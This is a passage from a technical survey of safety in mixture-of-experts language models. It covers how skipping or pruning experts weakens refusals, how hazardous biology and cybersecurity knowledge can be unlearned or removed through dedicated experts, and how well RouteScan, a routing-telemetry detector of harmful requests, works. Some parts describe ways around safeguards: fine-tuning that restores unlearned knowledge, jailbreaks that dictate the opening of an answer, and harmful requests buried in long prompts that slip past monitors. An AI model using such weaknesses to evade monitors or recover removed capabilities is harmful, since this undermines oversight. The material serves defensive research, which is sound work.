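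| Model | Experts per token | All experts | Fewer experts | Rescales weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 46.6 | 65.0 | No |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 24.2 | 33.7 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 43.6 | 50.2 | No |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 41.7 | 42.5 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 10.0 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 86.9 | 81.6 | Yes |

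The first three increases are statistically significant. Accuracy on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell by at most 1.8 points, so the usual check would have missed the change. Human annotators confirmed the effect on Qwen1.5-MoE, where they found a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers. By the same standard, they found a rise of 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could be chance. Measuring over-refusal wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the share of harmless questions that Qwen1.5-MoE refused fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which looks like an improvement.

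The last column suggests a cause that has little to do with safety experts. In a model that doesn't rescale, running fewer experts also shrinks the total contribution of the routed experts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping all the experts and reducing only their weights. This alone made all three affected models answer more harmful requests. When they removed the experts but restored the lost weight, harmful answers increased only in Qwen1.5-MoE. So in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the size of the total contribution seems to have mattered more than which experts were missing. Researchers who delete experts from such a model and see refusals fall should check for this effect before calling the experts safety-critical.

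Most of the change arose very early. Running fewer experts only for the prompt and the first word of the answer, then switching to the full model, reproduced 91% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. Running all experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that, kept all three models within 1.3 points of their original rates. This protection can fail when a jailbreak dictates the opening of the answer.

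These results are about skipping experts, not deleting them, and a pruned model usually still runs its full number of experts per token. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied small models that had whole layers removed. Their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51% after pruning. Retraining a pruned Qwen model on a mixture that included safety data restored its original behaviour, and it refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. When the mixture had no safety data, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones.

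### Calibration without harmful prompts

Calibration data that contains no harmful requests could lead a pruning method to delete experts that refusal depends on. Suppose an expert's average contribution is 3 on tokens from harmful requests and 0.4 on all others. If the calibration data is all code, its REAP score is 0.4. If one in 20 of its calibration tokens comes from a harmful request, the score rises only to 0.53. With a cut-off of 0.6, REAP would delete the expert in both cases. RAZOR gives rare large values more weight by using the root mean square instead of the plain average. With the one-in-20 mix, the expert would score 0.78 and survive.

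Calibrating on harmful prompts without answers might not be enough. The 12-of-32 test suggests that some experts become important only once the model starts writing, so the calibration data should also include refusals to those prompts.

Researchers have observed that pruning can remove abilities not represented in the text used to choose which experts to keep. Using web text led to the loss of coding ability, and using biomedical text led to the loss of general ability. When half of Qwen3.6's experts were pruned, adding 128 general examples to the biomedical ones raised its general score from 0.689 to 0.915 and lowered its score on medical multiple-choice questions by only 0.005. At 75% pruning, the same addition doubled the rate of unsupported content in literature summaries, from 17.9% to 35.8%. When so few experts remain, protecting one ability can mean losing another, and the same could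 happen with refusals.

The evidence for safety is less direct. *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* varied the proportion of safety data and found that expert pruning and merging were highly sensitive to it. This sensitivity fits the explanation but doesn't by itself establish that missing safety data caused the deletion of experts needed for refusal. Song and Zheng left safety text out of their calibration data and measured how far the pruned models' predictions drifted on safety text. Average drift is a weak substitute for counting refusals, because a change in the first word of an answer can turn a refusal into compliance while hardly affecting the average.

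A direct test would be to prune the same model twice with the same method, adding refused harmful requests to one calibration set and an equal amount of harmless conversation to the other. If the model calibrated without the refusals refused fewer harmful requests, researchers could restore the experts that were removed only from that model. If refusals then recovered with little change on other tasks, this would show that pruning with that calibration data had removed something specific to safety.

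### Pruning as part of an audit

Pruning can rule out many candidate experts at once. If a model still refuses as reliably after losing half its experts, none of those experts was necessary for the refusals tested. An auditor of gpt-oss-20b could set aside 384 candidates this way after one experiment. If refusals fall, the auditor can restore the deleted experts group by group to find which ones bring the refusals back. The search may identify several experts that contribute to refusal rather than one, and it can't show that any expert is sufficient for refusal.

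Lasby and colleagues have released some compressed models for others to use. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026), a study of how to repair such models after compression, advises a safety evaluation suited to the intended use before anyone deploys one. The original model's results can't replace this evaluation, nor can a good score on code or exams. The evaluation can take little time and hardware. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that 1,416 test requests take minutes to run and judge on one graphics card. The test should also include harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones.

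## Where dangerous knowledge sits, and whether training can move it

If a model's knowledge of pathogens or hacking were confined to a few experts, a developer could delete those experts before releasing the weights, and an auditor could watch for requests that use them. Ordinary training seems to concentrate such knowledge only weakly. A developer can deliberately concentrate it further, but so far much of it has remained in the rest of the model, and removing the dangerous knowledge has also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

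### A test of hazardous knowledge

Most research on this question uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) breaks down as 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Guessing scores 25%. It is a proxy because experts removed anything sensitive and kept knowledge that is a precursor or close to what an attacker would need. Recent open models do well on it. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, both MoE models, each score about 86% on the biology questions.

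Li and colleagues checked the proxy with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after training meant to remove the knowledge.

A high WMDP score doesn't show that a model could help build a weapon, which takes more than facts. A low score is ambiguous too. A broken model also scores about 25%, which is why researchers report MMLU scores alongside WMDP. The knowledge may also still be in the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that, without changing any weights, redirected a dense model's hidden states as it ran. This lowered the model's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point.

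### Where hazardous text goes

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fed DeepSeek-V2-Lite the documents that accompany WMDP, which cover subjects a model should forget. In each layer, about six to nine of the 64 experts handled most of the tokens. The pattern was stable, with two separate samples of the text sharing 87% of their six busiest experts per layer.

This looks like concentration, but the routing was not compared with routing on harmless text of the same kind. The biology documents are PubMed research papers and the cybersecurity documents come from GitHub, so the router might select the same experts just as often for any biology paper or any page about code. Some of these experts may also belong to the "standing committee" that Wang, Xu and colleagues found in this model.

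*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared routing on hazardous text with routing on Wikipedia articles and on harmless biology and cybersecurity documents. Experts that were heavily used on the hazardous text often ran much less on Wikipedia. But in each of the last four MoE layers, routing on the harmless biology and cybersecurity documents was closer to routing on the hazardous text than routing on Wikipedia was. At least part of the difference between the hazardous text and Wikipedia is therefore due to subject matter.

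### Unlearning through a single expert

Counting tokens shows where text goes, not where knowledge sits. Unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest, gets a little closer. The method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains a few layers to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\left\|h' - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\left\|h' - h\right\|^2$$

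where $h$ is a token's hidden state in the original model, $h'$ is the same token's hidden state in the model under training, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect everything else. Hazardous text ends up with hidden states that later layers can't use. On Mixtral, RMU cut the biology score from 74.8% to 34.0% and the cybersecurity score from 52.0% to 30.8%, while MMLU fell by only 1.1 points.

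Other MoE models fared much worse, and Zhuang and colleagues traced the damage to routing. As unlearning went on, the routers sent the hazardous text to different experts. This happened even when the routers' weights were fixed, because changes in earlier layers altered the hidden states the routers received. Much of the unlearning then took place in experts that had little to do with the subject, and general ability fell.

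Their remedy, SEUF, finds the expert with the highest average router weight on the hazardous text, trains only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty that keeps the router selecting it. This changes 0.06% of the model's parameters. The table gives percentage scores with RMU as the unlearning method:

| | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
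| Original | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.5 |
| RMU alone | 26.1 | 35.6 | 25.3 | 45.4 |
| RMU on SEUF's expert | 25.4 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 51.8 |

On Qwen1.5-MoE, the choice of expert clearly mattered. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a random expert instead of the chosen one lowered the hazardous score slightly more, but it also lowered MMLU by about two more points. Each figure comes from a single run.

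Even the Qwen result doesn't mean the knowledge was in that expert. One expert has very little capacity to store a field like cybersecurity. RMU trains the expert to disrupt the hidden state, and the disruption carries into every later layer, so an expert that processes most of the relevant tokens is a good place to block knowledge stored elsewhere.

Xie and colleagues think one expert is too few, because the hazardous text activates several. They also explain why general ability suffers. An expert's gradient during a common form of unlearning is

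$$-\,p^{f}\,\bar{g}^{f} + \lambda\, p^{r}\,\bar{g}^{r}$$

where $p^f$ and $p^r$ are the shares of tokens to forget and tokens to retain that reach the expert, $\bar{g}^f$ and $\bar{g}^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on retaining. If an expert runs on 40% of the hazardous tokens but 5% of the general ones, the pressure to forget has eight times the weight of the pressure to retain when $\lambda$ is 1. Their method, TRACE, trains only the experts that are unusually busy on the hazardous text and gives more weight to general tokens that reach them. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite it brought the average WMDP score down to 26.4% and kept MMLU at 55.4%, compared with 28.3% and 45.5% for SEUF.

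Zhuang and colleagues had found the opposite about how many experts to edit. Editing three experts in different layers cut MMLU to 28.5%, compared with 51.0% when they edited one. But they tested this with gradient ascent, which in its standard form has no term that protects other knowledge. The right number of experts to edit evidently depends on the training method, so it is poor evidence of how many experts hold the knowledge.

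Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that a model can also appear to have forgotten something because its router steers questions away from experts that still hold the answers. After one standard form of unlearning, the experts selected for text the model should remember had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.21 with the original selection, which means fewer than three in common for a router that picks eight. GRIP restricts changes to the router so that such text keeps its original experts. With full access to the weights, Zhu and colleagues recovered 11 percentage points of WMDP-Cyber accuracy after ordinary unlearning, 8 after SEUF and 3 after GRIP. Changing only the prompt recovered at least as much, so the forgetting may have been shallow for reasons unrelated to routing.

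### Building experts that come out

In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, proposed giving dangerous knowledge a place of its own. Their method, REX, adds new experts to a finished model, steers hazardous text into them, and removes them before release. The developer can keep the full version for authorized users. It has five steps:

1. For each expert, they subtract how often it runs on general web text from how often it runs on WMDP's hazardous text. They copy the eight experts per layer with the largest differences, together with their rows in the router, and scale the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength.
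2. They restrict which weights learn from which data. Hazardous text can change only the new experts and the routers. General text can change only the original experts and the routers, and the new experts can't run on it, so the originals have to manage without them. Attention and shared experts stay fixed.
3. They add two penalties that separate the routing. One asks the new experts to receive at least 65% or 75% of the routing weight on hazardous text, depending on the model, and at most 2% on general text. The other keeps them out of the selection on general text.
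4. They cut out the new experts and their router rows.
5. They clean up what is left by applying RMU to the remaining experts in three early layers.

The penalty that keeps new experts out of the selection is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\right)\right]$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the best score of any new expert, $s_K$ is the lowest score that would win a place among the originals, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If $s_K$ is 1.00 and the best new expert scores 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. It disappears once that expert scores 0.90 or less.

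In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this adds 320 experts to the original 10,240. Across three models, the copies took 17% to 27% of the routing weight on the biology text before they were trained. Since they inherited their router rows, this share roughly measures how much ordinary training had concentrated such text in a few experts. An even split would give eight experts only 3% to 6%. However, most of the weight still went to other experts, and the comparison was with general web pages rather than harmless biology.

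"Relocation" is slightly too strong a word for what happened. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology on Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues set the new experts' learning rate to zero, so the hazardous text trained only the routers and the new experts stayed almost exact copies of old ones.

### How much came out

The table gives percentage scores on WMDP after each part of the procedure, and on MMLU at the start and end. "Clean-up only" applies the same RMU step to the original model.

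| Model and subject | Original | Experts cut | Clean-up only | Both | MMLU, original | MMLU, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
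| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 71.9 |

Cutting out the experts accounts for less than half of the total drop in every row, and only about an eighth in the last. The "light" clean-up accounts for most of the drop.

The abstract reports that Qwen3.5's MMLU score changes by less than 3 points, but that figure compares the trained model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original model, the loss is 5.2 points. The worst side effect was in the cybersecurity version of Gemma 4, whose score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

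Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5, which raised its biology score by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%, and they conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. This doesn't quite follow, because removing the same experts before the clean-up lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%, and the experts didn't change in between. The clean-up must therefore explain the other 29.5 points. It trains some early experts to disrupt hazardous text, and the restored experts probably let the model process that text without the disruption and use knowledge that was in the rest of the model all along. Restoring the new experts only in the layers that the clean-up changed would test this.

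A random-expert control gives firmer evidence. On Intern-S2, removing the new experts left the biology score at 64.3%, while removing eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9%, averaged over five draws. MMLU was about the same in both cases. The control matches the number of experts removed but not their traffic, and by then the new experts handled most of the routing weight on hazardous text.

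### What later training restores

Before any further training, REX performed about as well as the best of nine other unlearning methods, with the lowest WMDP score in three of the six settings. RMU alone was less effective on biology questions for Qwen3.5, which still scored 44.1%, but it left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 82.4%.

The differences became large after Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. For REX, they put the new experts back, fine-tuned the full model, and then cut the new experts out. They also tried cutting the experts first and fine-tuning the rest. The last column shows the lowest score among the other methods, excluding those that had already wrecked the model.

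| Model and subject | REX before fine-tuning | Experts cut after fine-tuning | Experts cut before fine-tuning | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
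| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

The headline comparison uses the scores for experts cut after fine-tuning, which is right for a developer who fine-tunes a model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the public model can't restore the removed experts but can fine-tune what remains. The scores for experts cut before fine-tuning are a better guide to what that fine-tuning would achieve, and they are much less reassuring.

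On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the biology scores to 63.0% and 64.6%, almost exactly their levels after the experts were removed and before the clean-up (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have undone the clean-up but not the effect of removing the experts. Since the instructions contained no life science, the restored knowledge was presumably in the weights throughout. Fine-tuning on biology would be a harder test of whether the removal lasts.

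### Checking a design, or searching for one

An auditor who suspects that a model has developed biosecurity experts without the developer planning them has to search hundreds or thousands of candidates, rule out topic and traffic as explanations, and repeat the work for the next version of the model. With REX, the developer can give the auditor a list of experts and a statement of what they should do, and the auditor only has to check whether they do it.

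Applied to the published figures, the check already shows that routing missed some of its targets. The new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on biology text, close to the target, but only 35% to 47% on cybersecurity text. On general text the target was at most 2%, but the new experts in Intern-S2's biology version received 20.2%. An auditor could measure these shares from a log of expert identities and routing weights, then remove the listed experts and see whether the intended scores fall. The check can't rule out dangerous knowledge outside the listed experts, and the fine-tuning results show that a lot remained there.

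Other designs set aside a place for such knowledge from the beginning. Jin and colleagues describe SGTM, in which hazardous data updates only designated weights during pretraining, and GRAM, which uses a modular architecture to control access to what a model learns. Both require training from scratch. For comparison, Jin and colleagues applied SGTM's rule for restricting updates inside their expanded Intern-S2, without REX's extra routing measures. After they cut the new experts, and before any clean-up, the model scored 68.4% on WMDP's biology questions and 83.3% on MMLU. REX scored 64.3% and 82.3%. REX therefore removed more of the biology knowledge, but it lowered the original model's MMLU score by 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 for SGTM's rule. This is hardly a fair test of SGTM, because its rule stops knowledge from spreading and can do little once it has spread.

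### Dangerous and legitimate science

An obvious objection is that dangerous biology is mostly ordinary biology. A model that can't explain how viruses replicate is safer in one respect but little use to a medical student. Li and colleagues ran into this problem early, when RMU preserved a model's college biology but removed introductory virology and computer security along with the dangerous knowledge. They had prepared harmless biology and cybersecurity texts to protect such general knowledge, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles because training on the related texts taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget.

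Jin and colleagues measured the overlap by splitting MMLU into subjects close to the hazardous ones and all other subjects. The figures are for REX after the clean-up but before fine-tuning.

| Model and subject removed | Related subjects, before | After | Other subjects, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
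| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |

Most of this doesn't show in the overall MMLU score, because biology and health make up 15% of its questions and computer science only 3%. A 23-point loss in computer science lowers the overall score by less than one point.

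The objection is largely right, though the overlap isn't complete. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the biology versions' scores fell by about a third in biology and health, and by 84% to 92% on the hazardous questions. The biology and health average includes subjects that have little to do with weapons, such as nutrition, so the loss in virology may well be greater than the average suggests.

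On Intern-S2, the clean-up step alone lowered the hazardous biology score to 33.3% and left the related subjects at 85.8%. Fine-tuning then raised the hazardous score to 81.0%, so the clean-up had made the knowledge inaccessible without removing it. Among these results, the removal that lasted also removed ordinary biology knowledge.

Part of the trouble may be how REX chooses what to remove. It compares research papers with general web pages, which picks out experts for biology as a whole without separating the dangerous parts. Adding harmless biology to the general text would show whether REX can be more selective. Chemistry may be harder still. Li and colleagues left it out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability, and the later experiments on MoE models have covered only biology and cybersecurity.

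## Detecting harmful requests from routing records

An auditor can look for harmful requests without knowing which experts hold dangerous knowledge or take part in refusals. RouteScan, Lv and colleagues' detector based on GPU telemetry, separates harmful prompts from benign ones well in four small open models. In ordinary use, though, its false alarms would probably far outnumber its correct alarms, and there is no evidence yet that it detects anything a keyword filter would miss.

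### From thread counts to a risk score

RouteScan assumes that users send prompts, a cloud provider runs the model, and a regulator audits the service afterwards without seeing any text. For each request, the provider gives the regulator each expert's GPU thread count during prefill, as a stand-in for the number of tokens the expert processed.

If $n_{l,e}$ is the count for expert $e$ in layer $l$, RouteScan first computes the expert's share of its layer:

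$$p_{l,e} = \frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}}$$

Using shares removes most of the effect of prompt length. RouteScan then adds four statistics for each layer:

- Coverage is the fraction of experts that processed at least one token.
- Effective coverage is $e^{H}/E$, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares and $E$ is the number of experts. It is lower when a few experts do most of the work.
- The coverage gap is coverage minus effective coverage.
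- Concentration is 1 minus the ratio of effective coverage to coverage.

Suppose a layer of OLMoE routes a prompt's tokens to 40 of its 64 experts, but so unevenly that the entropy equals that of 24 equally used experts. Coverage is then 0.625, effective coverage 0.375, the gap 0.25 and concentration 0.4. At 68 numbers per layer, OLMoE's 16 layers give 1,088 numbers per request.

Many of these numbers will differ between harmful and benign prompts in one dataset but not in another. RouteScan therefore scores each number on how well it separates the two classes, and on whether the difference keeps the same direction across the training datasets and across random samples of them. It also slightly penalizes numbers from late layers, which Lv and colleagues suspect reflect the quirks of particular datasets. RouteScan feeds the highest-scoring numbers into a logistic regression, a linear classifier,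 and converts its output into a probability that the request is harmful. It flags requests with a probability above 0.5.

### Unseen datasets and unseen disguises

Lv and colleagues made a benign partner for each harmful prompt by replacing the harmful words and keeping the phrasing. They then held out one dataset at a time, trained RouteScan on the others, and tested it on the one they had held out. The table gives the AUROC on two types of GPU, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 5880:

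| Model | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | CatHarmfulQA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.976 / 0.983 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.987 / 0.993 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.989 / 0.964 | 0.971 / 0.980 | 0.951 / 0.950 | 0.982 / 0.981 |
| OLMoE | 0.991 / 0.999 | 0.967 / 0.984 | 0.919 / 0.934 | 0.985 / 0.991 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.996 / 0.998 | 0.983 / 0.986 | 0.928 / 0.927 | 0.988 / 0.988 |

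Even the lowest result, 0.919 for OLMoE on CatHarmfulQA, is far above chance. These results are impressive for a detector that has no access to the prompt's text, but they may not hold for models with a trillion or more parameters.

RouteScan also detected disguised harmful requests well. On Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Lv and colleagues trained it on plain harmful prompts and one type of disguise, then tested it on two other types. The AUROC ranged from 0.954 to 1.000.

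This second test is easier than it looks because only the harmful prompts were disguised, so a detector of odd or elaborate prompts could score just as well. Disguising benign requests in the same ways would show whether RouteScan responds to the harm or to the disguise.

### When one request in a thousand is harmful

Half of the prompts in these tests are harmful. On a real service the share is presumably tiny, so a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a balanced test can produce far more false alarms than correct flags.

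The published accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$ are enough to work this out. When the two classes are equal in size, the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches (TPR) and the share of benign prompts that it flags (FPR) are

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 + \text{TPR} - 2A$$

For gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench with the A6000, RouteScan had an accuracy of 0.9100 and an F1 of 0.9163. With 200 pairs of prompts, it must have flagged 197 of the harmful ones and 33 of the benign ones.

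Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests would then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which RouteScan would flag 985. It would also flag about 165,000 of the 999,000 benign ones, so only about 0.6% of its flags would be correct. About one request in seven would have to be harmful for half of its flags to be correct.

The same calculation for the other datasets gives very different answers. All the figures are for gpt-oss-20b on the A6000:

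| Held-out dataset | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | Flags that are right, at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.996 | 86.7% | 0.6% | 13% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.983 | 89.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.988 | 98.5% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.928 | 91.1% | 20.4% | 0.4% |

The AUROC is nearly the same on AdvBench and HarmBench, but the false-alarm rate is almost 30 times as high on HarmBench. RouteScan ranks the prompts well on both. The problem is the threshold, which is set on the training datasets and evidently falls at a different point in each new dataset's scores.

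A provider could raise the threshold until RouteScan flagged only one ordinary request in 1,000. Lv and colleagues don't report how many harmful requests it would still catch, which is the figure an auditor most needs. The AUROC gives only a rough idea. If the scores for harmful and ordinary requests followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.988 would mean catching about 54% of harmful requests at that threshold, and about a third of the flags would be correct. Under the same assumption, OLMoE's AUROC of 0.919 would mean catching only about 13%.

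### Near misses and ordinary traffic

The benign prompts in these tests were written to resemble harmful ones. Ordinary requests may be much easier to recognize as harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors of cyberattack requests on both kinds of benign prompt. Their selected probe, which reads the model's hidden states, flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks but only 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. If RouteScan's false alarm rate on HarmBench fell by the same factor, from 16.5% to 1.7%, about 5% of its flags would be correct.

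I wouldn't rely on that factor, because ordinary traffic could also be harder for RouteScan to classify. All its benign training examples are harmful prompts with a few words changed. A pasted spreadsheet or a long conversation about a holiday resembles neither class, and a linear classifier can give such inputs almost any score. Running the detector on ordinary conversations would settle this with little effort.

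Rare harm is a problem for every detector, and developers usually deal with it by checking in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe on the hidden states screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. The whole system flags 0.05% of production traffic. RouteScan's regulator can't run the second stage without asking for the text, which the design is meant to avoid, and at HarmBench's rates nearly every conversation it asked for would be harmless.

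Counting flags across a whole service wouldn't help much either. At those rates, if harmful requests doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, the share of requests flagged would rise from 16.58% to 16.66%. A small change in what ordinary users ask about could easily hide that increase.

### Harm, topic or a few key words

An AUROC of 0.98 seems hard to square with the evidence that routing mostly follows topic and wording.

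The simplest explanation is that replacing the key words also changes the topic. If "How to make a bomb" becomes "How to make bread", the phrasing stays the same but the subject changes from explosives to baking, so a router that responds only to topic would treat the two prompts differently. Across a whole dataset, the harmful prompts would share a set of dangerous subjects that the benign prompts lack.

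Routing shares contain enough information about subject matter for this. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, trained a linear classifier on the same kind of expert shares that RouteScan uses. With 80 prompts on OLMoE, it distinguished four categories unrelated to harm (code, maths, stories and factual questions) with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

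A linear detector can still identify harmful requests when topic strongly affects routing, because it can cancel out the effect of topic. Suppose that topic moves the shares of experts A and B up or down together, by anything from −5 to +5 percentage points, and that a harmful request also raises A's share by 1 point and lowers B's by 1 point. A's share alone gives an AUROC of only about 0.60. Subtracting B's share from A's removes the effect of topic and gives an AUROC of 1.00.

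Lv and colleagues saw something similar in an early test on paired prompts from another dataset, HEx-PHI. Harmful and benign prompts fell in the same regions when arranged by overall similarity, but a method that used the labels to find the best separating direction reached an F1 of 0.892. A detector can therefore separate the classes even when topic and phrasing dominate the overall pattern. The test doesn't show whether the separating direction corresponds to harmful intent or to dangerous vocabulary.

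### What a word filter might do

RouteScan's published comparisons don't include a classifier that uses the prompt's text or a probe that uses hidden states. This is a serious gap because the two prompts in each pair differ in their wording.

Probes on hidden states have already shown this problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on dense models to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, with accuracy above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% on the same data. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, the probes called most of the new prompts harmful, and accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%. Paraphrasing the harmless versions restored most of the accuracy, so the probes had largely learned how harmful prompts are phrased.

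RouteScan avoids this mistake because its benign training prompts have the same phrasing as the harmful ones. However, this design may push the detector towards the other shortcut that Wang, Wei and colleagues found, relying on alarming words. Their probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

Three additions to RouteScan's tests would do most to separate harm from vocabulary:

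- A word-counting classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts with the same held-out datasets, would show how much the words alone can achieve.
- Harmless questions that contain alarming words, and harmful requests in mild language, would show whether RouteScan follows the meaning when it conflicts with the vocabulary.
- A second harmless rewrite of each benign prompt would show how far the score moves when key words change but harmfulness doesn't.

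If the word counter matched RouteScan, RouteScan's results wouldn't be evidence that routers recognize harm. Telemetry could still be useful to a regulator who isn't allowed to see the words, but it would be a private substitute for a keyword filter and have the same weaknesses.

Because the telemetry comes from prefill, even a detector that did recognize harm would detect it only in the request. It could flag the same number of requests whether the model refused every harmful request or complied with them all. To audit the model's behaviour, Lv and colleagues would have to record telemetry during generation and label the answers.

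### Short requests in long prompts

RouteScan may also miss a harmful request inside a long document. The reason is in its arithmetic. If the detector gives weight $w_{l,e}$ to each expert's share, and the layer picks $k$ experts for each of $T$ tokens, then

$$\sum_{l,e} w_{l,e}\, p_{l,e} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l}\sum_{e \in S_{l,t}} w_{l,e}\right)$$

where $S_{l,t}$ is the set of experts that layer $l$ selects for token $t$. Apart from the four layer statistics, which play a secondary role, the detector's score is thus an average of one score per token. Two telling tokens make up 13% of a 15-token prompt but 0.13% of a 1,500-token prompt.

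Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over all the tokens can miss most attack requests in long prompts. Their simplest probe, which averages a linear score this way, missed 14% of short attack requests but 99% of those placed in very long prompts full of computer code. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed only 3% of the long ones. They worked with hidden states, so the size of the effect may differ for routing.

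RouteScan can't use this remedy because its counts are totals for the whole prompt. A provider could record separate counts for each part of the prompt, but these would also reveal more about the text. RouteScan was tested on benchmarks of mostly short requests, so its published results give little idea of how it would handle long ones.

### Routing compared with text and hidden states

The most careful comparison of routing with its alternatives concerns reasoning, not harm. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 maths problems and split its written reasoning into 78,955 short segments. A language model labelled each segment as one of six behaviours, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work. They then trained linear probes to predict the label of a single token from different signals. The scores are F1 averaged over the six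 behaviours:

| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 0.096 |
| Router logits, best layer | 0.608 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 0.659 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.658 |

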